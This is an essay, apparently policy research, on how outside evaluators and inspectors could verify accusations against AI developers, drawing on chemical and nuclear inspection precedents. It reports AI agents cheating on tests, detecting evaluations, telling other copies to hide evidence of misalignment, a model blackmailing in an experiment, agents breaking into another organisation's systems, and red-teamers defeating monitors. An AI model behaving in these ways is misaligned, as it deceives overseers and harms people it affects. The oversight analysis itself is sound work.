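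| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; hardware samples to take apart; sites and staff at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model they examined is the one customers use, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 auditor may examine any system or decision and follows major training runs as they happen. At AAL-4, several teams with no shared dependencies check the company and each other, and some try to defeat the monitoring.

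The rival's charge against X shows why the difference matters. An AAL-1 audit of X-4 could be accurate without examining the secret model. An AAL-2 auditor might notice an odd gap in the computing records, but couldn't rule out a hidden training run. An AAL-3 audit should detect a large hidden run. If X had instead trained its ordinary model a little further on virology data, the run might be small enough to escape notice, and only AAL-4 is meant to detect runs that small.

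In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 audits very difficult and AAL-4 audits infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Their estimates also depend on methods of detecting undeclared training that were still immature. METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data most resemble AAL-2 in depth, although METR was studying a much narrower question than the company's overall risk.

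The paper also deals with companies that withhold evidence. Auditors would compare public documents with private ones and pick logs at random. If a company refused access without adequate justification, they would draw an adverse inference, counting the refusal against it. Accountants similarly qualify their opinion of a company's books when they can't obtain the records.

But an adverse inference doesn't give auditors access to a closed data centre, and these audits are mostly collaborations with the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could make audits a condition of contracts, and insurers a condition of cover, which would put pressure on X without compelling it. They don't provide a procedure for a rival's complaint, though an auditor with continuous access to X's infrastructure would hardly need one. The difficulty is with developers that have no such auditor, which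 may include a small company, a foreign laboratory or a defence ministry, because somebody has to suspect them before anyone investigates.

### How an accusation leads to a chemical weapons inspection

*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an arms control treaty, lets any member state that accuses another of breaking the treaty request a challenge inspection. Member states have agreed in advance not to refuse these inspections. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can go to any site in the accused state, including one it never declared.

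The timetable comes mainly from an annex to the treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

1. The accuser sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, a committee of 41 states. The request must identify the state, the type of site, the provision at issue and the circumstances of the suspected violation, with "all appropriate information" behind the concern. The Director-General checks that it is complete.
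2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all the members, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.
3. The Director-General tells the accused which site the inspectors will visit at least 12 hours before they land. No national of either state may belong to the team.
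4. The inspectors and the accused negotiate the perimeter of the site. The accused may propose a different boundary, but it must enclose the whole area that the accuser requested. Meanwhile the accused has to record vehicles leaving the site, and once inspectors arrive they can monitor the exits themselves.
5. The accused must give access within the requested perimeter no later than 108 hours after the team lands. It may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has concealed is innocent.
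6. The inspectors have up to 84 hours for the inspection. Their report gives the facts they found and assesses how much access and cooperation they received. Every member state receives a copy.
7. The Council considers whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right. If there was abuse, the Council examines whether the accuser should bear some of the cost.

The inspectors establish the facts and the Council judges them, so a technical team never has to declare a government guilty. The voting rule also favours the accuser. Blocking a request takes the votes of 31 of the Council's 41 members, so a member that abstains or misses the meeting in effect helps the inspection go ahead. However, an accuser that invents a charge risks an embarrassing review afterwards.

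The timetable suits chemicals better than AI models. The accused can have five days between learning which site will be inspected and letting inspectors in. That may not be enough time to remove every trace of nerve agent from a building, but X could delete a model in minutes or send a copy abroad. Watching the exits wouldn't help much either, because the annex exempts people and their private cars from inspection on the way out, and a model can fit on a drive in someone's pocket. An AI version would have to require X to preserve its logs and stored models from the moment of notice, preferably with a copy held by an outsider.

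### Why no state has ever requested one

As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty came into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States with suspicions had instead asked the organisation for other kinds of mission, mostly improvised for the occasion, in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. The Secretariat itself "cannot initiate any investigation", according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

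A government that makes a formal accusation takes several risks, as Greengarden (then a law student) explains in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). The accused may retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. It may also obstruct the inspectors, which would discredit the procedure if nobody responded. The accuser must also provide the information behind its concern, which may expose an intelligence source. In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tons of chemical agent but never requested an inspection. One American expert suspected the US government wanted to protect its sources.

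States disagree about whether an accuser must exhaust consultations before requesting an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must. The European Union disagrees, and its reading seems to fit the text better, since states "should, whenever possible" consult "without prejudice" to their right to request an inspection. Even so, the U.S. State Department (2024) prefers in most cases to try diplomacy first and treats a challenge inspection as an escalation. Once every government thinks of it that way, requesting one becomes a hostile act, and governments have another reason to avoid it.

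Syria is the most striking case. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syrian chemical weapons, including a research centre at Barzah, where the Americans aimed 76 missiles. Greengarden argues that governments with enough intelligence to choose these targets had enough to request a challenge inspection. OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah under a separate decision of the Council and found nothing inconsistent with the treaty, but Syria had known of the first visit more than five weeks in advance. A challenge inspection would have given it much less time to prepare. Greengarden accepts that Syria would probably have refused to let the inspectors in.

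Some governments may have given up a programme because they feared an inspection, and we wouldn't know, so the power isn't necessarily useless. But a power that everyone hesitates to use probably deters less each year it goes unused. The power also needs maintenance. In May 2025, 51 member states had still not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter the country, and 107 had not provided a radio frequency for inspectors to use.

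AI companies might behave differently, since American companies challenge each other's advertising dozens of times a year. But the accusers with the best evidence could still be reluctant. If X's rival learned of the secret model from an engineer it had hired from X, a detailed accusation might expose the engineer to a lawsuit and prompt X to demand an inspection in return. A rival relying on rumour would have less to lose. An AI inspectorate could therefore receive mostly weak accusations.

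### Special inspections and North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, can investigate without an accusation. States that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material, and inspectors routinely check the declarations. If the agency considers a state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may include places the state has not declared. The state is supposed to agree to the extra access, but if it doesn't, the agency's Board of Governors can declare the matter essential and urgent, and can report a continued refusal to the United Nations Security Council.

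In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and might have more than it declared. American satellite photographs then showed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for the waste. Hans Blix, who headed the agency, requested a special inspection of both sites in February 1993. North Korea replied that they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme, and accused the agency of serving the United States.

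The Board saw the photographs and demanded access. In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its reactors and put off the inspection question for years. The agency never carried out the special inspection it had requested, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

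The power to demand access let Blix turn a technical discrepancy into a specific request, and other governments learned a good deal from North Korea's refusal. The photographs came from a hostile state, but the agency also had its own samples, which made the charge harder to dismiss as American propaganda. The agency still couldn't get in. A state can refuse access even when it has no right to, and other states then have to decide what they are prepared to do about it.

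Companies are much less able than governments to resist an investigation. If X refused entry to a regulator with statutory powers, the regulator could get a court order and X's directors could face penalties. The case for compulsory investigation is therefore considerably stronger for companies than for governments, including governments that protect their own AI companies from foreign inspectors.

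After the North Korean case and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the agency's members approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. More than 140 states have since brought one into force. These states declare more, including certain research, uranium mines and the manufacture of some nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit places that the usual inspections don't cover, generally with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples to look for undeclared work. They can use these visits to resolve questions about a declaration before anyone has to make a formal accusation.

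The AI equivalent would be for X to declare all its data centres and large training runs. If inspectors noticed that one site had used far more electricity than its declared work required, they could visit the next day. The visit would be routine, so it would cast less suspicion on X than a special inspection.

### Triggers and whistleblowers in proposals for AI

Several proposals for international AI agreements borrow from these precedents, but they differ on what should trigger an inspection. A draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, borrows most directly. It would restrict the development of very capable AI and let a new international agency carry out challenge inspections based on "credible information" about forbidden activity. The information could come from governments or from individuals, whom the treaty would protect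 as whistleblowers. An executive council would have to approve each inspection by majority vote, whereas in chemical arms control an inspection proceeds unless a large majority stops it. The need for approval would make a well-connected state much harder to inspect.

A 2024 review by Akash Wasil and colleagues covers ten ways of detecting unauthorised training or data centres. It lists whistleblowers among the methods that need little or no access from the suspected country, and inspections of data centres and developers among those that need the country's approval. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed that states combine six largely independent ways of verifying an agreement. Three rely on chips or devices attached to them, and the other three, which include whistleblower programmes, rely on people.

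Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, AAL-4 auditors would make regular unannounced visits whether or not anyone had made an accusation. Insiders could earn a bounty for disclosing computing power that the company had not accounted for. The paper suggests that audits at this level may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Other proposals focus more on cooperation than on suspicion. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers and evaluators join one organisation that would coordinate tests and responses to risk. X and its rival could both be members, so if the consortium ever heard accusations, it would need a rule like the one that keeps the accuser and the accused out of the OPCW Council's vote.

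Whistleblowers matter so much in these proposals because a covert programme has to employ people. X's engineers would know about the secret model long before an outsider noticed unusual electricity use. But an engineer who wants to tell an evaluator may have little protection. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, forbids retaliation against certain safety employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. It doesn't mention private evaluators. A law that added approved evaluators to the list would let the engineer go directly to someone who understood the evidence.

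The evaluator would also have to hide its source. If it asked X only about a run in June at one data centre, X might guess who had talked. It could instead request the records of every large run that year from every site and check the June run among the others. A bounty would help to compensate an engineer who risked their career and company shares by coming forward. It would also attract people with malicious or imagined claims, so the evaluator should pay only when it can confirm the claim independently.

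### An admission test for accusations

A body that can compel access needs a test for deciding which accusations deserve it. A reasonable one would require an accusation to be specific, checkable, supported by some evidence and within the body's remit. Applied to X, it might work like this:

| Condition | A charge that would fail | A charge that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "X is doing reckless things in biology" | "X trained a model on virology data at its northern data centre between March and June" |
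| Checkable | "X would hide such a model if it had one" | "The centre's computing records will show a run that X did not declare" |
| Supported by some evidence | An advertisement for a biologist | A former employee's signed account and a matching internal message |
| Within remit | "X copied our user interface" | "X had to report this model to its regulator and did not" |

The second condition is easy to neglect. Inspectors can check it by asking what they would expect to find if the charge were false. If the rival would treat a lack of evidence as further proof of X's cunning, the inspectors can't settle the charge and should decline to investigate it.

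The body shouldn't require proof of the charge to open an investigation, or reject an accuser for having an interest in the outcome. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group plainly wanted to damage the government, but it named a place that others could check, and inspectors who visited the following year found a uranium enrichment plant under construction.

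As a hypothetical example, suppose that the body receives 50 accusations a year, of which five are true, and that the test lets through four of the true ones and about one in ten of the false ones. The body would open eight or nine investigations instead of 50, and about half would confirm the accusation. If each investigation took as much work as METR's study of Anthropic, the test would save more than 2,700 person-weeks a year, but one true accusation a year would go uninvestigated. A body worried about pathogen models might accept more false accusations about them to miss fewer true ones, and apply a stricter test to accusations of less dangerous misconduct.

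The body could also start by asking for an explanation, which is simpler than an inspection. Under Article IX, a state must answer a request for clarification within 10 days. The body could likewise give X 10 days to explain the suspicious run. But if X is accused of concealment, the body should first order it to preserve its records, because the request will alert X and give it a chance to destroy them.

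The hardest problem for this test is that a developer that conceals a programme well leaves accusers little evidence to cite. A strict test would therefore exclude some of the cases for which people want the power, while a lenient one would let almost anyone search a competitor. Random inspections can partly solve this problem because they need no accusation, but they are intrusive and most would find nothing.

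### Abuse, espionage and trade secrets

Companies that oppose such a power worry first about abuse. Rivals could misuse it, as they could any complaints procedure, and a government could use inspections to punish a company it disliked. The admission test should stop the most baseless accusations, particularly if neither the accuser nor the accused helps decide which ones are admitted. The body could also keep the accusation confidential until it has a finding, and charge an abusive accuser for the inspection. The bill wouldn't deter a company worth a trillion dollars. Publishing a finding that the company had abused the procedure, or requiring stronger evidence before hearing its next complaint, might deter it more. Abuse by a government is harder to prevent, and the best protection is probably a right for the accused to challenge the inspection quickly in court.

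The risk of espionage is a more serious objection to investigations in AI than in chemistry. A chemical inspector can test a sample for listed substances and learn almost nothing else about the factory, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the accused limit the analysis to those substances. In an AI company, the evidence is often itself a trade secret. The training data that would show whether X taught its model virology might also show a rival how X makes its models so good.

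Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries already let outsiders examine valuable secrets. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could similarly work only on X's premises, divide the material among themselves, and face legal penalties for leaks. They could test a model in a secure environment that shows them the results without letting them copy the model. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

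These measures would protect X's secrets fairly well against a careless inspector, but less well against one secretly working for a foreign intelligence service, because anyone who understands X's methods well enough to judge the evidence can remember some of them. A developer could reasonably object to particular inspectors on these grounds, as long as it couldn't keep rejecting them until the evidence was gone.

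X could also use secrecy as an excuse. Under the treaty, the accused may cover a machine but must then find another way to show that it is harmless, and can't use national security to hide a violation. Similarly, X might refuse to reveal its training methods but let inspectors run an agreed search of the data for pathogen research. If it offered no alternative, the inspectors would record this in their report.

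Governments haven't entirely given up the right to refuse inspections. When the US Congress passed a law to implement the chemical weapons treaty in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. A president could easily make the same claim about inspecting an American AI laboratory that does secret military work, and other countries would then expect the right to refuse inspections of their own laboratories.

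## Whether technical evidence can settle an accusation

Even with every legal power they wanted, inspectors inside an AI company would still have to prove whether an accusation was true. One example confirms an accusation that something exists or happened, but to refute it inspectors have to rule out every place where an example might be. If the accusation is that the company failed to do something, such as run a test it had promised, one genuine test report refutes it. Most of the accusations that worry people, including those about dangerous capabilities and covert programmes, are of the first kind, so technical evidence can confirm them much more firmly than it can refute them.

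### Dangerous capabilities

Suppose someone claims that a model anyone can download will guide a novice through making a nerve agent. An evaluator can confirm this with one good demonstration, and it doesn't matter much if getting it took some luck. The evaluator gets the model to produce the instructions, and a chemist checks that they are correct and go well beyond what a novice could easily find elsewhere. Anyone else with the model can then repeat the demonstration.

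A failed attempt is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but the evaluator may also not have found the right prompt, a safety filter may have blocked the answer, or the model may have detected the test and performed below its ability.

The more access evaluators have, the more of these explanations they can exclude. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With "black-box" access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. They can't try every prompt, so the result depends heavily on which techniques they think of. With "grey-box" access, they can also fine-tune the model, which may bring out abilities that its safety training has suppressed. They can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible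 next word, so they need fewer attempts to get a precise estimate. With "white-box" access, they can examine and alter the model's internal activity, which can expose capabilities that prompting misses.

Evaluators also need time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or re-run failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. Some evaluators have had much deeper access since the autumn of 2026. Even an evaluator with a week of black-box access might catch X's model giving advice on pathogens, but if the evaluator found no such advice, X could hardly claim that the model had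 been cleared.

Positive results can be wrong too, particularly when they are scores and not demonstrations. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, none of which it considered robust, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated cheating. The lowest figure put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. If a rival had accused OpenAI of hiding a model that could do a month's work alone, the rival would have quoted METR's highest estimate and OpenAI would have quoted METR's lowest.

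Repeating the test might not have settled the matter. When METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. METR also believed that the wording of its instructions could affect how often the model cheated. The right scoring rule depends on the accusation. A faked solution is a failure if the accusation is that a model can do a researcher's job, but for the accusation that a model can get around the limits of a test environment, extracting hidden source code is closer to a success.

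METR's overall conclusion about the model relied partly on test scores from OpenAI. That is sensible in a cooperative evaluation, but in a dispute the accused developer would supply some of the evidence for its own defence.

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well or hide an ability. Apollo had a similar concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For this reason, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed. A later model that seemed much better behaved could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

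Proving what a model tends to do is harder still. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave several models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, said that the researchers had closed off the alternatives until the harmful option looked best, although the model could always have accepted being replaced. The experiment shows that the model can blackmail someone, but not that it is likely to blackmail an ordinary customer.

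Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, though they also found some good ones. If a rival accused X of releasing a model that blackmails people, an evaluator would need to measure how often the model does this in realistic situations. The evaluator would also need to test the model when it had nothing to gain from blackmail, to check that it was not merely following instructions.

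Backdoors are an extreme case of the same asymmetry. The trigger may be a single phrase, which evaluators are unlikely to guess. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors are very hard to detect with black-box access, even with the full training data, but easier to detect with white-box access. The American centre can examine the internals of a Chinese model that anyone can download, so it has a reasonable chance of confirming a backdoor. Finding the trigger would not show whether the developer planted the backdoor or someone else added poisoned text to the training data.

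### Concealed incidents and broken commitments

Accusations about incidents depend on records. One authentic log of an agent entering another organisation's system confirms that the incident happened. The absence of such a log may mean that there was no incident, that the developer deleted the log or that its monitoring missed the behaviour.

Outsiders can test the monitoring. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. Models may also try to hide what they have done. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR during the GPT-5.6 Sol test included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

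An investigator could make a clean record more informative by staging incidents. If X's monitors caught 18 out of 20 staged escapes, their failure to record a real one would be fairly good evidence that none had happened, but it would be weak evidence if they caught only five. The staged escapes would have to resemble what a real agent might do, and investigators might not think of everything an agent could try.

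Evidence can settle some accusations that a developer broke a commitment, but not others. If a developer promised to test every model for help with pathogens before its staff used it, its records of when it tested a model and when staff first used it could settle whether it kept the promise. An investigator would have to check that nobody had altered the dates and that the developer had tested the right model. If the developer promised "appropriate" safeguards, no measurement can settle the dispute until people agree on what is appropriate. Accusations that a rival copied a developer's model by distillation also depend mainly on records, in particular the accusing developer's usage logs.

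### Looking for a covert programme

Nuclear inspectors can often measure something physical. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could tell certain types of missile apart by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts such measurements with the methods for examining AI models, which don't yet produce conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. But a secret training run needs chips, electricity, a building and people, and researchers have proposed ways to look for each.

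An early and influential scheme came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. It had three parts:

1. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training.
2. Developers would keep enough records to prove to an inspector how they had trained the model in the snapshot.
3. Authorities would monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked ones.

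The third part is chip accounting. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so tracking new ones is feasible, but millions are already in use. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that the research organisation Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That would limit the size of a hidden cluster, but the limit would be very high. For comparison, the American developer xAI had computing power equivalent to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware, at the end of 2025.

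Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the same figure, 660,000 H100-equivalents, as its median estimate of what smugglers had taken to China by then in breach of American export controls. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates, one based on alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on the number and size of sellers on the Chinese grey market. The first depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, for which Epoch assumed a median of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. This assumption is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

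Missing chips don't prove that anyone is training a secret model. According to press reports that Epoch cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The discrepancy is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show where the other 50,000 or so are or what they are being used for.

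Inspectors can also look for the building. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and need cooling, but these signs become less distinctive as the facility gets smaller. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling visible from outside | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small | Cryptocurrency mines, factories, large hospitals, some 335 to 1,325 known data centres |
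| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, thousands of ordinary data centres |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of medium-sized commercial customers |

A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognises data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this single analysis for their claim that satellites can find facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, though they note that intelligence agencies may do better. The claim also assumes that nobody is hiding the facility. When they drop that assumption, they can't rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

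Satellite images are therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses them to plan its inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024).

A dangerous programme may not need a large site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 100 of them sustained 40% of that speed, they would reach the limit in about 29 days, and they could fit in a shipping container that looks like any other from above.

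Developers can also divide the work between sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) warns that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small clusters, so inspectors would have to find several sites and recognise that they were part of the same run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that even data centres with a few hundred chips may be difficult to exempt from monitoring.

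Company X could train its pathogen model in a publicly known data centre. Satellites wouldn't help then, and inspectors would need records of what the chips had computed. On-site inspections are possible with today's technology, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they can't provide continuous monitoring. An inspector who arrived in July would have to rely on records to learn about a training run that ended in June.

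Software can monitor chips continuously without seeing the model or its data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from only the physical effects of a chip's work. Over five rounds, they alternately improved the monitor and the disguises, testing 20 families of disguise on nine chip models. The monitor was right 98.2% of the time overall, but only 43% to 87% of the time on the hardest unexpected workloads, including disguised ones, and a company hiding training would presumably choose a disguise that works.

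Even if the monitor made mistakes on innocent jobs at its overall rate, 10,000 such jobs would produce about 180 false alarms, and inspectors would have to ask X about each. The monitor also covers only the chips it runs on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes another way to record what a cluster does, leaves undeclared chips out of its scope. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also check the design of new data centres for hidden rooms.

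Interviews can reveal things that evidence from hardware doesn't, such as the purpose of a run that looks ordinary. Scher and colleagues propose that international inspectors use interviews mainly to spot-check what a country has reported, and they expect whistleblowers to come forward. But a small programme employs few people, and some of them may not know what the model is for. Researchers also can't measure how often interviews would expose a well-kept secret in the way they can test a satellite program on known data centres.

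### How far a search should change the odds

Suppose that X has a 10% chance of running the secret programme before anyone looks. Inspectors have a 60% chance of detecting it if it exists, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if it doesn't. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the true figures for such a search. Among 1,000 companies in X's position, the results would on average be:

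| Result of the search | Programme exists | No programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Clean | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

After an alarm, the chance that X has the programme is 60 out of 105, or about 57%. After a clean search, it is 40 out of 895, or about 4.5%. In general, if *p* is the initial chance, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the chances are:

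- after an alarm: *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)
- after a clean search: *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

The next table changes only the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Chance of a programme after an alarm | Chance after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36% | 8.1% |
| 60% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 67% | 1.2% |

The lowest detection rate is Epoch's median guess for chip smuggling. At that rate, a search that finds nothing is hardly evidence that there was nothing to find. The highest is about what nuclear safeguards aim for when a state diverts a significant amount of material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that target and infers that inspectors would miss about 10% of undeclared enrichment. That inference seems optimistic, since it is easier to notice that declared material is missing than to find an undeclared plant. A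 search for a hidden training run would probably be even less reliable.

People will also disagree about how likely the charge was before the search. If X's rival starts at 50%, a clean search with the original detection and false alarm rates should lower that to about 30%, so the rival could accept the inspectors' work and reasonably remain suspicious. If someone else starts at 1%, an alarm should raise that to only about 11%, so they should still think the charge is probably false.

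A second search helps if it is independent of the first. Starting again from 10%, two clean searches would lower the chance to about 1.9%, and two alarms would raise it to about 94%. But if both teams used the same computing records from X, any gap in those records would affect both searches, and the second result would add much less. The searches would be closer to independent if one team studied the chips and the other interviewed staff.

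An "alarm" here means a suspicious sign, such as 20 days of computing time that X can't explain. If inspectors follow it up and find the pathogen model on X's servers, the chance that the accusation is true rises from 57% to nearly 100%. An evaluator should follow up an alarm before publishing, because treating alarms as proof would falsely accuse and damage an innocent company in 45 of those 105 cases.

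### Wording the findings

"We found no evidence of a secret model" is more accurate than "there is no secret model", but an evaluator could truthfully write it after only reading the developer's website. The evaluator should therefore also state which records it searched and the smallest training run they would reveal. If it can estimate the chance that its search would miss a real programme, it should publish that too.

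METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a reasonable model for capabilities. METR gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and described the model as a low-risk incremental improvement with regard to automated AI research and uncontrolled self-copying. A reader can see that this is not a judgement about biological weapons. In a dispute, the evaluator would need to be just as careful about what its evidence doesn't show:

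| What the evaluator found in X's case | Justified wording | Unjustified wording |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed a week of black-box tests | "We did not obtain pathogen instructions by prompting the model for five days" | "The model cannot help design pathogens" |
| The model gave correct instructions | "The model gave correct instructions in 3 of 50 attempts" | "X built a weapons assistant" |
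| 20 days of computing time are missing from the records | "X has not accounted for this computing time" | "X carried out a secret training run" |
| The regulator has no notice about the model | "We found no notice in the regulator's files" | "X broke the law" |

A test of X's model can't reveal why X trained it on virology data. A company that hoped to sell the model to vaccine researchers and one that hoped to sell it to a weapons programme might use much the same data and get much the same scores. Messages between X's managers could help show X's purpose, but someone would have to interpret them, and people don't always write down their reasons. A model's own intent is also hard to establish. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher, told Transformer that "scheming requires intent", and an evaluator who has steered a model towards a harmful act can't easily show that the model would have done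 it unprompted.

A test also can't determine whether X broke the law. An evaluator can check whether X used enough computing power to meet a reporting threshold, but a court would have to decide whether further training of an old model creates a new one that X must report.

Evaluators may have to defend their findings in court. In January 2024 Apollo warned that AI companies might go to court over decisions to keep a system off the market, and that the evaluations behind those decisions would have to be trustworthy. X's lawyers would ask how often the tests give the wrong answer and who chose the scoring rule. An evaluator could answer from its records if it had reported what the model did in 50 attempts. If it had called the model a weapons assistant, it would have to defend an untested claim about X's purpose.

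## What an investigation is worth when the accused sets its terms

Evaluators can word their findings carefully and still leave an accusation unanswered, because the accused company decided what they could examine. If company X showed them only its records from January and February, they could write an accurate report that missed a secret training run in March. So far, evaluators have had inside access to AI companies only with the companies' consent, and how much others should infer from the results depends on the terms of that consent.

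The best-documented example is METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI chose the dates and supplied the data, and the investigators recorded these limits in unusual detail.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR published its proposal for independent investigations of AI incidents on 28 July. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, and its team started work at the company's offices that evening. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood, was under contract to it. OpenAI brought the team in without an order from any court or regulator, while its own staff were still trying to understand what had happened.

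The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI also use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did different copies of the models collaborate significantly?
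7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. That question was fair because a badly designed test can push agents towards cheating, but the answer could also shift attention from OpenAI's model to the test. Nobody added a question about whether OpenAI should have noticed the attack sooner.

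METR had also proposed investigating whether the misbehaviour was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement excluded all three questions, as well as OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. A senator who wanted to know whether OpenAI had been careless would have asked about the excluded topics first.

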